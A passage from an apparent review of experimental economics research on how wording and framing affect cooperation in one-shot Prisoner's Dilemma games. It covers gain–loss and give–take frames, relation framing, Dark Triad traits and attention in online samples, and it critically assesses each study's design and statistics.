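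The punishment in Düsseldorf enforced a norm, but it also changed which choice earned more money. If every amount from 1 to 9 cents was equally likely, a partner's punishment cost the participant 50 cents on average. Defecting on a cooperator then brought 20 − 50 = −30 cents, compared with 10 for cooperating. Defecting on a defector still brought 0, compared with −10. With half of the partners cooperating, a participant who always cooperated broke even on average, and one who always defected lost 15 cents a round. In money terms this was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a selfish player would have done best to cooperate. The words "I cheat" may have helped participants to see why they were losing money, or to expect the punishment sooner. Neither effect would tell us much about a one-shot game in which cooperation is a sacrifice.

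The first experiment is closer to the one-shot game but matches it only in the first round. By the tenth round a participant has seen about half of the partners cooperate, whatever the options are called. If a label works by raising the expectation that others will cooperate, this feedback should soon remove its effect. The lack of an effect is therefore weak evidence of how the labels would affect strangers who meet once, and it is roughly what one would expect under the belief account.

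The second experiment's effect on cooperation could also be due to chance, as could the contrast between the two experiments. The reported effect size corresponds to a gap in cooperation of about 8 percentage points. The test treats 1,860 choices, 20 from each person, as if each came from a different person, but some people cooperate nearly always and others almost never. If individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, a gap between two groups of about 46 people would need to reach roughly 10 points to be significant.

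The labels had a more consistent effect on punishment. In both experiments, participants who had cooperated were more likely to punish a defecting partner when the partner's choice was called cheating (p < 0.001 and p = 0.007, from the same kind of test). Participants who had defected also punished other defectors more often under the moral labels. Punishment of cooperators did not change. A partner who took the 20 cents cost the participant the same amount in both groups, but participants treated it as a worse offence when the button was labelled "I cheat".

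## Gains and losses, giving and taking

Gain–loss and give–take frames change how the payoffs are described, rather than the game or the choices. Neither frame should change participants' final earnings, but keeping earnings equal requires arithmetic that some experimenters left out or got slightly wrong.

### Turning winnings into losses

To convert the standard table, the experimenter gives both players the same starting sum and subtracts it from every payoff. With 28 cents, the largest payoff in the table, no outcome adds any money:

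| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −$0.08, −$0.08 | −$0.28, $0.00 |
| **Player 1 defects** | $0.00, −$0.28 | −$0.20, −$0.20 |

If both players cooperate, each loses 8 of their 28 cents and keeps 20. If both defect, each loses 20 and keeps 8. If only one defects, the defector keeps all 28 and the cooperator keeps nothing. These final earnings are the same as in the standard table, and defecting still leaves a player 8 cents better off whatever the other does.

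The loss group needs the starting sum so that both groups play for the same money. Without it, the loss group would end up 28 cents poorer than the gain group in every cell. Putting minus signs in front of the gain group's payoffs would not work as a substitute, because players would then lose 8 cents less by cooperating than by defecting, making cooperation the selfish choice.

Prospect theory, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, gives a reason to expect an effect. It holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, perhaps twice as much. A player who values a stranger's cents at a fraction *w* of their own cooperates in the standard table if *w* is above 0.4. In the loss version, cooperating means losing 8 more cents so that the stranger loses 20 fewer. If the player's own losses count double but the stranger's do not, the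 player cooperates only if 20*w* is more than 16, so *w* must be above 0.8. If both count double, the comparison is 40*w* against 16 and the threshold stays at 0.4.

In *Gain-Loss Frames and Cooperation in Two-Person Social Dilemmas*, De Dreu and McCusker (1997) assumed that losses count double, whether they fall on oneself or the other player. Doubling doesn't change which choice a person prefers, but it widens the gap in value between the choices, so they expected people to follow their own inclination more strongly. They predicted that people who care about the joint total would cooperate more when facing losses, and that people who care only about themselves would cooperate less.

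They tested this on students in Groningen, whom they first sorted by how they divided points with a stranger. The 74 they could classify each played four dilemmas for lottery tickets, starting either with nothing or with 22 points to lose. The frame had no overall effect. Students who favoured the joint total cooperated in 3.0 of the four games when facing losses and 2.1 when facing gains, while those who favoured themselves cooperated in 0.6 when facing losses and 1.6 when facing gains. Competitive students rarely cooperated under either frame. The groups had only 9 to 16 people, and the difference in the first group was not significant at the 5 per cent level. Two further experiments, in which the rule for earning tickets set the participants' motive, also supported the prediction.

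Even here the totals do not quite match. The four loss tables subtract 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, 28 in total, but the starting sum was 22. Students in the loss group therefore finished 6 points behind students in the gain group who made the same choices.

De Dreu and McCusker also counted 18 earlier studies of social dilemmas and negotiations. Losses reduced cooperation in eight, increased it in four and made no difference in six. De Heus, Hoogervorst and van Dijk (2010), in *Framing prisoners and chickens*, later found no difference between gains and losses in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

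### Loss framing and the Dark Triad

The largest online test, by Deutchman and Sullivan (2018) in *The Dark Triad and framing effects predict selfish behavior*, examined whether Dark Triad traits predict defection and whether the framing of the game changes that link. The Dark Triad is three personality traits at ordinary, non-clinical levels: Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation for personal gain), narcissism (a sense of superiority and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness).

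The study recruited 1,798 MTurk workers in the United States and India through TurkPrime, a service that manages MTurk studies, and paid each $2. As planned beforehand, it excluded 194 who did not finish the survey and 204 who failed an attention check, leaving 1,400.

Each person played once, in one of four versions. Half read a non-social version, in which they and "the other player" chose between Option A and Option B for points. The other half read a social version, in which they could "Cooperate" with or "Betray" a friend, and the outcomes were years of freedom and time with friends and family. Within each half, some participants read about gains and others about losses. Everyone had to correctly work out the result of all four combinations of choices before continuing.

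The payoffs were hypothetical, and participants had no real partner. They watched a loading screen for about six seconds and believed that the software was connecting them to someone.

| Version | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Gain | 57.9% |
| Loss | 50.7% |
| Social | 63.8% |
| Non-social | 44.7% |

The loss wording lowered cooperation by 7 points (margin of error about 5 points, p = 0.007). The social wording raised it by 19 points (p < 0.001), more than Engel and Rand's market story lowered it.

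That 19-point gap is hard to interpret because the social version changed the choice labels, the story, the units and the partner all at once. People can expect a friend to return a favour or resent a betrayal after the experiment ends, so a game with a friend isn't really one-shot. Deutchman and Sullivan acknowledge that the word "friend" may have brought in this expectation.

The 7-point gap between the gain and loss versions may partly reflect a worse outcome in the loss version rather than a different description of the same outcome. In the article's example, two players who both choose Option A "each earn 10 points" in the gain version and "each lose 10 points" in the loss version. A starting sum of 20 points in the loss version would make these equal, but the article does not mention one, so participants who took the numbers literally finished 20 points lower in that version. The points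 were worth nothing, though, so it is unclear how much participants cared about the difference.

The exclusions are a smaller worry. They removed 22 per cent of the original sample after the experimenters had assigned people to versions, and the prison story may have held people's attention better than the points version did.

### Personality and the frame

Participants filled in a 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire after the game. Of those in the top quarter of scores, 52.1 per cent had defected, compared with 40.1 per cent in the bottom quarter (p = 0.002). Because the questionnaire came after the game, defecting may itself have made participants readier to agree with cynical statements.

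Deutchman and Sullivan expected high scorers to defect in both frames if the traits simply make people maximise their own earnings, and to defect especially often when facing losses if the traits make people individualistic, as De Dreu and McCusker use the term. The estimated interaction between score and frame was almost exactly zero (−0.004 in log-odds, p = 0.97). But its margin of error was about 0.22 either way, and the personality effect itself was only 0.17 per standard deviation of the score, so the data are consistent with a trait effect several times larger in one frame than in the other. The social wording did not interact significantly with the overall score either (p = 0.159).

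When Deutchman and Sullivan split the Dark Triad score into its three parts, only Machiavellianism predicted defection. Its link to defection was weaker in the social version (p = 0.044), while the link for psychopathy was stronger there (p = 0.034). They decided on this analysis after the fact, and their own checks did not confirm that the questionnaire measures three separate traits. With that many interactions in one model, two p-values just under 0.05 are weak evidence.

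### When the loss group really ends up with less

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Differences in cooperation between social dilemmas of gain and loss*, ran their experiments on Sojump, a Chinese survey platform similar to MTurk, with real partners and real money. In one experiment, 264 people each played a single game. Cooperation was 58.3 per cent when the payoffs were gains and 43.9 per cent when they were losses (p = 0.019). In another, 237 people each played eight games, and the gap was again 14 points.

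The final earnings were not equal, however. Sun and colleagues illustrate the design with a game in which both groups receive a fee of 3 tokens. Two cooperators win 2 tokens each in the gain version and leave with 5, while in the loss version they lose 1 each and leave with 2. The loss group ends up 3 tokens behind whatever the two players choose. Sun and colleagues made the earnings unequal on purpose, to study what happens when times are actually bad, and they call the difference one of "domain" rather than frame.

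The comparison that matters for framing is in a footnote. In a supplementary study, 521 people each played one of four games, and in two of the groups the starting sum made the final earnings match.

| Comparison | Final earnings equal? | Gain | Loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 264 people | No | 58.3% | 43.9% | 14 points |
| Sun and colleagues, supplementary study, domain groups | No | 57.4% | 39.7% | 18 points |
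| Sun and colleagues, supplementary study, frame groups | Yes | 46.9% | 41.2% | 6 points |
| Deutchman and Sullivan | No starting sum mentioned | 57.9% | 50.7% | 7 points |

The 6-point gap between the equal-earnings groups is not significant (p = 0.354), and its margin of error is about 12 points, so the true gap may be zero or as large as the one in the other rows. Sun and colleagues conclude that domain and frame have different effects. They call their test of that difference nearly significant, but its p-value of 0.173 is well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

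They suggest that a larger starting sum makes people more cooperative, that the prospect of losses makes them less so, and that the two effects cancel out when final earnings match. The cooperation rates fit this loosely. The two loss groups cooperated about equally, at 40 and 41 per cent. The gain group that received a fee on top of its winnings cooperated more than the other gain group, at 57 against 47 per cent, but that gap could also be due to chance.

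Sun and colleagues also measured what people expected and wanted, in a study of 237 people who faced both domains. Participants predicted defection by their partner 64 per cent of the time under losses and 55 per cent under gains, and they divided money more selfishly under losses. Because participants really did have less under losses, these shifts show how people respond to worse outcomes and provide little evidence about the effect of wording.

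### Players who know game theory

Arend (2023), in *Testing Behaviors in the Play of an Expected Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a gain–loss change on 200 MTurk workers in the winter of 2020–21. The participants were unusual because they had all completed at least 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of 97 per cent or more, and had passed two filter questions, one on finding the dominant choice in a small game and one on calculating the expected value of a bet. They earned $8.92 on average for about 22 minutes.

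Each worker played several games against a hypothetical rival, always choosing between cooperating, defecting and an unspecified mix of the two. One game was an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Two were "expected" games, in which the players choose before a coin toss decides which of two payoff tables counts. The two tables average out to the same Prisoner's Dilemma. Half the workers saw only payoffs of zero or more, and the other half saw some negative ones.

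In the ordinary game, 77 per cent defected under both versions, and 16 per cent cooperated under one and 19 per cent under the other. Of the three games, only the second expected game showed a significant effect, with cooperation at 28 per cent without negative payoffs and 15 per cent with them (p = 0.03). The negative version also changed more than the sign of the payoffs. In the first expected game, cooperating was clearly the safest choice only when some payoffs were negative, and subtracting the same constant from every payoff could not produce that difference.

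Cooperation in the ordinary game was far below the usual rate of about half, so a loss frame could not lower it much. The filter probably explains much of the low rate, since workers who can spot a dominant choice tend to make it, and Arend told them to find the best option against a rival who did not exist.

The priming treatment changed the order of the games. Workers who played the ordinary game first cooperated 12 per cent of the time in the first expected game, compared with 24 per cent for workers who had not yet played the ordinary game (p = 0.04). So playing one game can affect behaviour in the next, even among experienced players. In studies where each person plays several games, some of the apparent effect of a frame may come from earlier games.

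Suchon (2025), in *The emergence of cooperation in the loss domain*, found that losses also raised cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The experiment deducted losses from a starting sum, so that any strategy had the same expected earnings in both frames. Under losses, participants tried cooperating more often, but they also punished defection more harshly and were slow to forgive it. Players in a one-shot game have no later round in which to punish or forgive.

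For the one-shot game, the best guess is that framing payoffs as losses lowers cooperation by a few percentage points when final earnings are equal. A test would need about 750 people per frame to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 7 percentage points, and about 1,200 per frame for a gap of 6.

### Giving and taking in Cologne

Framing the choice as giving or taking seems to have a much bigger effect than framing it as a gain or a loss. Goerg and colleagues ran their Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory at the University of Cologne, where 106 participants each played once, 52 in a give frame and 54 in a take frame. Each player started with 100 Talers, the laboratory's currency.

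In the give frame, players could transfer any whole number of their own Talers to the other person, and the experimenters doubled the transfer. A player who transfers *a* and receives a transfer of *b* earns

100 − *a* + 2*b*.

In the take frame, players could transfer any number of the other person's Talers to themselves, and the experimenters doubled whatever remained for its owner. A player who takes *s* from a partner who takes *t* earns

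*s* + 2(100 − *t*).

The two are the same game. Leaving 30 Talers means taking 70, so if *s* is 100 − *a* and *t* is 100 − *b*, the second formula becomes the first. If one player gives 30 and the other gives 80, they earn 230 and 80, the same as if the first takes 70 and the second takes 20.

Cooperation was more than twice as high in the give frame as in the take frame (p < 0.001). The difference was 36 points in a regression that allows for the many people at the extremes, and 31 points after also accounting for age and sex. The instructions did not use the words "give" or "take", so the effect came from the direction of the transfer alone.

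After choosing, participants guessed how much the other person would transfer and how much that person expected from them, and earned 10 Talers for each correct guess. Both guesses also implied more cooperation in the give frame (p < 0.001). This fits the belief account of the Stockholm experiments, but Goerg and colleagues accept that they can't tell from the guesses whether beliefs caused the choices.

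In the dictator game, 96 deciders divided 200 Talers that initially belonged either to them or to the recipient. The frame made no significant difference to what they did (p = 0.699) or to what recipients expected. The estimated effect of the take frame was a drop of about 4 points, with a margin of error of about 18. The contrast between the two games does seem real here, because their estimates differ by about 32 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in sixty experiments.

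The dictator result also helps to rule out a more mundane explanation, that instructions offering an "opportunity to transfer" money may nudge people to transfer some. Transferring means cooperating in the give frame and defecting in the take frame, so the nudge could produce the whole effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the nudge should then have worked on dictators as well, and it did not.

Other wording can still change dictators' choices, as the verb "steal" did. Antinyan, Corazzini and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the framing when studying social preferences in the domain of losses* that dictators' generosity also depended on which loss frame the experimenters used.

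Giving and taking do not correspond exactly to losing and gaining. De Dreu and McCusker explain that earlier researchers often treated giving to a common fund as the loss frame because the giver's own money shrinks, although the group gains. Some of those studies found less cooperation when people gave than when they took from a common resource, the opposite of the Cologne result. De Dreu and McCusker avoided the give–take design for this reason, and because the two acts may evoke different norms, such as sacrifice for giving and selfishness for taking.

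### What an online repeat would have to keep

An online replication should start from the original instructions, which Goerg and colleagues published. It would need the neutral "transfer" wording, equal starting sums, doubling, and a choice of any whole number from 0 to 100. Each person should play one game in one frame against a real partner, and guess the partner's behaviour only after choosing. Both frames have to run at the same time, as in each Cologne session, so that the two groups come from the same pool of workers.

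The article gives the value of a Taler as 0.08 euro cents, but the instructions give 0.08 euros. The instructions are almost certainly right, since 100 Talers would otherwise be worth 8 cents. Participants therefore started with about 8 euros, many times what most online games pay. Anyone repeating the experiment online has to decide how much to pay, because if a repeat for cents found a smaller effect, it would be unclear whether the sample or the money was responsible.

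Understanding is harder to hold constant. In Cologne, confused participants could raise a hand and ask. Online workers can't, and the take frame's rule is more awkward because players have to work out what doubles after they have taken their share. Comprehension questions should therefore cover the same final earnings in both frames, and the main analysis should include participants who fail them.

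How participants enter their decisions also matters. The Cologne participants wrote theirs on paper, but many online surveys use a slider. A slider that starts at zero starts at no cooperation in the give frame and at full cooperation in the take frame, so workers who barely move it would shrink the framing effect or even reverse it. Having workers type their decision into an empty box avoids this problem.

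## Listing the outcomes or saying what happens when choices match

The Cologne instructions changed whose money moved. A smaller change is to leave the choices alone and describe the four outcomes in a different order. Hsee, Imas and Li (2025) compared two such descriptions in *How Framing Influences Strategic Interactions*. Outcome framing lists the result of every combination of choices. Relation framing gives the result if the two players choose the same action and the result if they choose different ones. Researchers have typically used outcome framing, while people often use relation framing when they talk to each other.

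### The standard table in both versions

Suppose that A means cooperating and B means defecting. An outcome version of the standard table could read:

- If you choose A and the other player chooses A, you each earn 20 cents.
- If you choose A and the other player chooses B, you earn nothing and the other player earns 28 cents.
- If you choose B and the other player chooses A, you earn 28 cents and the other player earns nothing.
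- If you choose B and the other player chooses B, you each earn 8 cents.

A relation version needs only two sentences:

- If you both choose the same option, you each earn 20 cents if it is A and 8 cents if it is B.
- If you choose different options, the player who chose A earns nothing and the player who chose B earns 28 cents.

Both versions give every payoff, so a careful reader could work out either one from the other. But the relation version puts 20 next to 8, a comparison that favours cooperating. The comparisons that favour defecting are 28 with 20 and 8 with nothing, and for each the reader has to take one number from each sentence. In a payoff table, the two numbers in each of these comparisons are in the same column.

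Hsee and colleagues found that relation framing significantly increased the share of people who chose the action that was best for the pair. It also increased people's belief that their partner would choose the same action, and the researchers conclude that this change in belief caused the change in choices. Both effects appeared in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other.

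*How Framing Influences Strategic Interactions* cites work by Dean Pruitt from 1967 on "decomposed" games, which describe each option by what it gives to oneself and to the other player. In the standard game, choosing A gives the other player 20 cents and choosing B gives oneself 8. The transfer version that many online studies use is a game of this kind. A player can read it without thinking about the partner's choice, whereas relation framing describes the game mainly by whether the two choices match.

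### Why a higher belief is not enough

In the Stag Hunt, a change in belief alone can explain a framing effect. Suppose two players earn 9 cents each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt a hare, and that if they choose differently the hare hunter earns 8 and the stag hunter nothing. A selfish player who believes the other will hunt the stag with probability *q* expects to earn 9*q* from the stag and 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) from the hare, so the stag is better if *q* is above seven eighths. A description that raised this belief from 80 to 90 per cent would switch the player's choice from hare to stag.

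The same reasoning fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish player earns 8 cents more by defecting, whatever they believe the other player will do. The Stag Hunt result therefore supports the claim that relation framing changes beliefs, but it can't explain why changed beliefs would make anyone cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Conditional cooperation is one explanation, since relation framing might make some people confident enough that the other player will cooperate for guilt to make them cooperate too. *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas* relates the link between expecting cooperation and cooperating to two motives, fear of earning nothing instead of 8 cents and greed for 28 cents instead of 20. Players who are more optimistic about the other's cooperation have less to fear but more to gain from greed, so optimism should increase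 cooperation only among people who defect mainly out of fear.

Conditional cooperators may have different motives. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig‐Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, distinguish guilt, which depends on what people think others expect of them, from reciprocity, which depends on what they expect others to do. Their data fit both motives. Relation framing could affect either belief, because a player who reads "if you both choose the same option" may think the partner hopes for a match as well as planning one.

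### Treating one's own choice as a sign

The other explanation is that a player, even one with no concern for her partner, may treat her own choice as evidence of what the partner will do. She may think, "People like me are probably thinking the same thing, so if I cooperate, my partner probably will too."

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky described this kind of behaviour in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Many of their participants defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to cooperate or defect, but cooperated when they did not know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who would make the same choice whichever way an uncertain event turned out should make that choice before finding out. Conditional cooperation does not explain this pattern well, because these participants defected even when they knew the other player had cooperated.

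Shafir and Tversky discuss quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence something it cannot, without really believing that it does. They apply the same analysis to Newcomb's Problem, a thought experiment in which a very reliable predictor has already filled or left empty a closed box. The box contains a million dollars if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take a visible thousand dollars as well. Taking both always earns a thousand dollars more, but people who take only the closed box tend to find the million.

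How strong would the sign have to be? Let *q*<sub>C</sub> be the chance that the partner cooperates if the player cooperates, and *q*<sub>D</sub> the chance that the partner cooperates if the player defects. Cooperating is then worth 20*q*<sub>C</sub> cents and defecting 20*q*<sub>D</sub> + 8, so a selfish player cooperates if

*q*<sub>C</sub> − *q*<sub>D</sub> > 8/20 = 0.4.

If the partner has a 75 per cent chance of cooperating when the player cooperates and a 25 per cent chance when the player defects, cooperating earns 15 cents on average and defecting earns 13. If the second chance rises to 50 per cent, defecting earns 18. In general, cooperating earns more only if the gap between the two chances exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner. In Engel and Rand's less generous table, the gap would have to exceed 80 percentage points.

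Ordinary statistical reasoning does not produce a gap of 40 points. Suppose a player thinks every cooperation rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If she counts her own choice as a sample of one, she should expect a rate of two thirds after cooperating and one third after defecting. That gap of 33 points is too small, so she should still defect. If she had also seen the choices of 18 other people, the gap would be less than 5 points.

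Among Fulker and Riedl's freelancers, cooperators' and defectors' estimates of how many others would cooperate also differed by only 24 points, less than the 33 that the payoffs required. This compares different people, and any one freelancer may have seen a closer link between her own choice and her partner's. But it suggests that selfish players would need an unusually strong sense of similarity to cooperate for this reason.

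Some researchers think that people do have such a sense. The psychologist Joachim Krueger, in the abstract of a talk at the University of Zurich, describes a theory in which people predict others' behaviour from their own choices and then choose what would earn them the most. He reports experiments in which people who projected their own choices onto others more strongly were more likely to cooperate. It is unclear whether projection causes cooperation, because a person who has already decided to cooperate may expect others to do the same partly to feel less foolish.

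*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* argues that if two players are so alike that they are bound to choose the same action, they are really choosing between 20 cents each and 8 cents each, so cooperating is rational even for selfish players. The paper suggests that people who share beliefs and an identity are more likely to think this way. It also notes that cooperation tends to fall as the reward for defecting on a cooperator rises, as the theory predicts, but this is weak evidence because guilt and simple greed would produce the same pattern.

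Relation framing would be an effective way to encourage such thinking. Its first sentence is about both players making the same choice, and it gives the earnings for the only two outcomes possible if their choices must match. The framing may also lead people to ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Krueger treats this as a separate theory, team reasoning. A person reasoning this way picks A because it is better for the pair, and any optimism about the partner may come afterwards.

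### Conditional cooperators or wishful matchers

Hsee and colleagues found that participants expected more cooperation from their partners under relation framing, but this finding does not distinguish conditional cooperation from reasoning by similarity. Conditional cooperators cooperate more when they expect their partner to cooperate. People who treat their own choice as a sign of their partner's choice also expect cooperation when they cooperate themselves. Either group would report higher expectations under relation framing.

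The average belief about how many others will cooperate could rise even if it had no effect on cooperation. Suppose that cooperators expect 70 per cent of others to cooperate and defectors expect 40 per cent, and that relation framing raises cooperation from 50 to 60 per cent for a reason unrelated to beliefs, such as making the 20 cents easier to notice. The average belief would then rise from 55 to 58 per cent because there were more cooperators. Columbus and colleagues faced the same difficulty with perceived conflict.

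A better experiment would ask participants how likely their partner is to cooperate if the participant chooses A, and how likely if the participant chooses B. If relation framing works through conditional cooperation, both answers should rise together. If it works by making people treat their own choice as a sign of their partner's, the gap between the answers should widen. Asking both questions might suggest a link between the two players' choices that participants had not thought of, so some participants should choose without seeing the questions.

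Researchers could also ask participants what they would do if the partner had cooperated and if the partner had defected, then have them play the ordinary game in one of the two frames. Someone who would defect in both cases is not a conditional cooperator. If relation framing made such people cooperate when they did not know the partner's choice, that would be good evidence for reasoning by similarity and would repeat Shafir and Tversky's pattern.

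Listing the partner's possible choices can itself affect people's answers. *Cooperation preferences and framing effects* raises this problem for group contribution games, in which most people say they would contribute more as others contribute more. Experimenters usually show the others' possible contributions all at once, in order from 0 to 20, and this ordering may prompt people to match them.

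Changing the letters would test the role of matching choices more directly. If A meant cooperating for one player and defecting for the other, the relation version would state that players who choose *different* letters earn 20 or 8 cents each. The 20 and 8 would still appear together, but participants could no longer reach the 20-cent outcome by imagining a partner who picks the same letter. If the effect persisted, it would more likely be due to the grouping of the payoffs than to imagining a matching partner.

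Until someone runs such tests, conditional cooperation seems the safer explanation for most people, because it needs only a modest rise in optimism among players close to their threshold, whereas reasoning by similarity needs a gap of 40 points in the standard table. But some of Shafir and Tversky's participants cooperated under uncertainty for reasons other than a wish to return cooperation, and relation framing may affect such people too.

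Each explanation also implies that relation framing should work less well in some conditions. When two cooperators earn 20 cents each and two defectors 16, the sentence about matching gives participants only a weak reason to choose A, so the effect should be smaller. The effect should also disappear among participants who already know what their partner did, because the framing can no longer change their belief about the partner.

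### Does the wording hide the case for defecting?

Relation framing could also raise cooperation by confusing people, but it would have to confuse many of them to produce a large increase. In the experiment by Horton and colleagues, people who failed a comprehension question cooperated about 15 points more often than people who passed. If relation framing made a further 20 per cent of participants fail, and they behaved like the others who failed, cooperation would rise by only 3 points. A 10-point rise would require two thirds of the sample to become confused, which is hard to believe when the framing is only two short sentences.

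But a participant can know every payoff and still not compare them. Shafir and Tversky's other 1992 paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, describes how this happens. People may have one good reason to choose an option if an event occurs and another if it doesn't. When they don't know whether it will occur, they may have no clear reason and choose something else, because they are often reluctant to think through each case. A player who knows that the partner cooperated can defect to earn 8 cents more, and one who knows that the partner defected can defect to avoid earning nothing. Under relation framing, a player who doesn't know the partner's choice has to assemble both arguments for defecting from separate sentences, while the first sentence already contains the argument for cooperating.

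If relation framing instead made the game clearer, cooperation should fall, as Mack and Knight thought it did with clearer choice labels. It might not fall if people had previously missed how much two players gain when both cooperate.

A standard comprehension check makes this hard to study because it can undo the frame. Deutchman and Sullivan made participants work out the result of all four combinations of choices before they could continue. Anyone who does this after reading a relation version has in effect read the outcome version as well. Engel and Rand went further and asked which choice earns the participant the most, the comparison that relation framing makes less obvious. An experimenter who asks such questions before the choice may therefore find a smaller effect than one who asks them afterwards.

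Asking the question after the choice would show whether cooperators under relation framing had noticed that defecting pays 8 cents more whatever the partner does. If they answered correctly as often as cooperators under outcome framing, it would be unlikely that relation framing raises cooperation by hiding the argument for defecting. If they answered incorrectly much more often, part of the effect would come from their failure to compare the payoffs, and reminding them of the 8 cents should remove that part.

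## The same games in a laboratory, on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific

The wording of a game makes some participants miss the argument for defecting, but participants who barely read the game dilute any effect of its wording. Gupta and colleagues estimated how common these inattentive participants are by giving the same four one-shot games to 74 students in a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh, 548 MTurk workers and 385 people on Prolific.

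The researchers spent about $1,650 on each group, at about $22 per student, $4.36 per Prolific participant and $3 per MTurk worker, so the groups differed greatly in size. Everyone chose between "A" and "B" and saw the same dollar amounts. The students received $6 plus their earnings from one game picked at random. Online participants received a smaller fixed fee and a one-in-ten chance of being paid for one of their games. Those who failed a question about the rules did not play.

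### Two games with an obvious answer

Two of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas, one harsher than the other. The remaining two could be called no-conflict games, because a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other player does. The table gives the player's own earnings.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only the player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher dilemma | $21 | $2 | $28 | $8 |
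| Milder dilemma | $19 | $8 | $22 | $9 |
| No-conflict game 1 | $17 | $12 | $16 | $10 |
| No-conflict game 2 | $15 | $16 | $10 | $11 |

In no-conflict game 1, cooperating earns $17 instead of $16 against a cooperator, and $12 instead of $10 against a defector. It also raises the pair's total, so both a selfish player and one who cares about both people's earnings should cooperate. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat defection in these games as a sign that the participant did not understand the game or did not look at it.

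A spiteful player might defect in no-conflict game 1, where defecting costs the player $1 or $2 and the other person $5 or $6. Spite can't explain defection in no-conflict game 2, where defecting costs the player $5 and gives the other person an extra $1. On Prolific, 9 per cent defected in game 1 and 6 per cent in game 2, so spite explains at most a few of the mistakes.

Among the students, 10.8 per cent defected in at least one no-conflict game, compared with 12.2 per cent on Prolific and 36.9 per cent on MTurk. These figures understate inattention, because someone who clicks at random will cooperate in both games one time in four. Dividing the students' 10.8 per cent by three quarters gives an estimated inattention rate of 14.4 per cent in the laboratory, compared with 19 per cent on Prolific and 60 per cent on MTurk.

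The "noisy" participants in these estimates include some who seemed to pick whichever option came first, as well as those who seemed to choose at random. On MTurk, 51 per cent of participants seemed to choose at random and another 8 per cent seemed to pick the first option. On Prolific the figures were 18 and 1.5 per cent, and in the laboratory all the noise was random.

In a 2023 version of the paper, Gupta and colleagues lowered the MTurk estimate to 55 per cent, made up of about 45 per cent who chose at random and 11 per cent who took the first option. The new figures fit the raw data better, because they predict that 37 per cent of MTurk workers would defect in at least one no-conflict game, which matches the observed share, while the 2021 figures predict about 41 per cent.

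### The order of the options as a frame

Gupta and colleagues varied the order of the options without changing any payoffs, so they could identify the people who took the first option. For about two thirds of participants, cooperating was option A and mutual cooperation was at the top of the table. For the rest, cooperating was option B and mutual cooperation was at the bottom.

On MTurk, cooperation in every game was about 14 points lower when defection came first. This effect was nearly as large as that of Engel and Rand's market story, although only the layout and lettering had changed. Among students in the laboratory, the order made no detectable difference to the share who made a mistake.

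If one frame lists cooperation first and another lists it second, inattentive participants can produce an apparent framing effect even when the wording has no influence. This applies to any comparison in which option "A" means cooperation in one condition and defection in the other, and to the letter effect that Gächter and colleagues found in participants' beliefs. Randomising the order within each frame removes the problem.

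### How each group responded to money

The two dilemmas test a different quality, which is whether participants react when cooperation becomes cheaper. In the harsher dilemma a player gives up $6 or $7 by cooperating, and in the milder one $1 or $3. Gupta and colleagues summarise the difference with an index by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, which divides the gain from mutual cooperation by the gap between the best and worst payoffs:

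(mutual cooperation − mutual defection) / (lone defector − lone cooperator).

The index is 0.50 (13/26) for the harsher dilemma and 0.71 (10/14) for the milder one, compared with 0.43 for the standard table and 0.11 for Engel and Rand's second table. Gupta and colleagues expected cooperation to rise from 48 per cent in the harsher dilemma to 65 per cent in the milder one, based on laboratory data from Charness and colleagues.

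The 2021 version found a rise in the laboratory and almost none online. The 2023 version added 74 Pittsburgh students who took part by video call, and 541 MTurk workers from a list vetted by CloudResearch (formerly TurkPrime).

| Group | Participants | Noisy (2023 estimate) | Rise in cooperation from harsher to milder dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory | 74 | 14% | 12.2 points |
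| Students by video call | 74 | 22% | 12.2 points |
| CloudResearch list | 541 | 16% | 7.4 points |
| Prolific | 385 | 18% | 1 point |
| MTurk, unfiltered | 548 | 55% | slight fall |

The two student groups are small, and a change of 12.2 points is a net change of nine people in each. But the identical result suggests that playing from home does not make students less sensitive to payoffs. If so, the difference between students and online workers must come from the people or the pay.

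The Prolific figure is the most surprising because these participants were nearly as attentive as the students in the laboratory. About 57 per cent of them cooperated in the harsher dilemma and 58 per cent in the milder one. In all, 42 per cent cooperated in all four games, compared with 28 per cent of the students.

Gupta and colleagues interpret this as weaker sensitivity to the dilemma, but the stakes also differed. In the harsher dilemma, a student who defected gained $6 or $7 if the game counted, which had a one-in-four chance, so the expected gain was about $1.60. For an online participant it was about 16 cents. Stakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because workers on the CloudResearch list played for the same amounts as people on Prolific and responded more to the dilemma.

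To check whether online participants respond to payoffs at all, Gupta and colleagues recruited new samples and added two harsher games. In the harshest, two cooperators earned $14 each and two defectors $13 each, while a lone defector earned $25 and a lone cooperator $5. Cooperation in that game was 32 per cent on Prolific and 34 per cent on the CloudResearch list, compared with 58 and 60 per cent in the milder dilemma. The 26-point gap in both samples is about half the 48 points predicted from the laboratory data.

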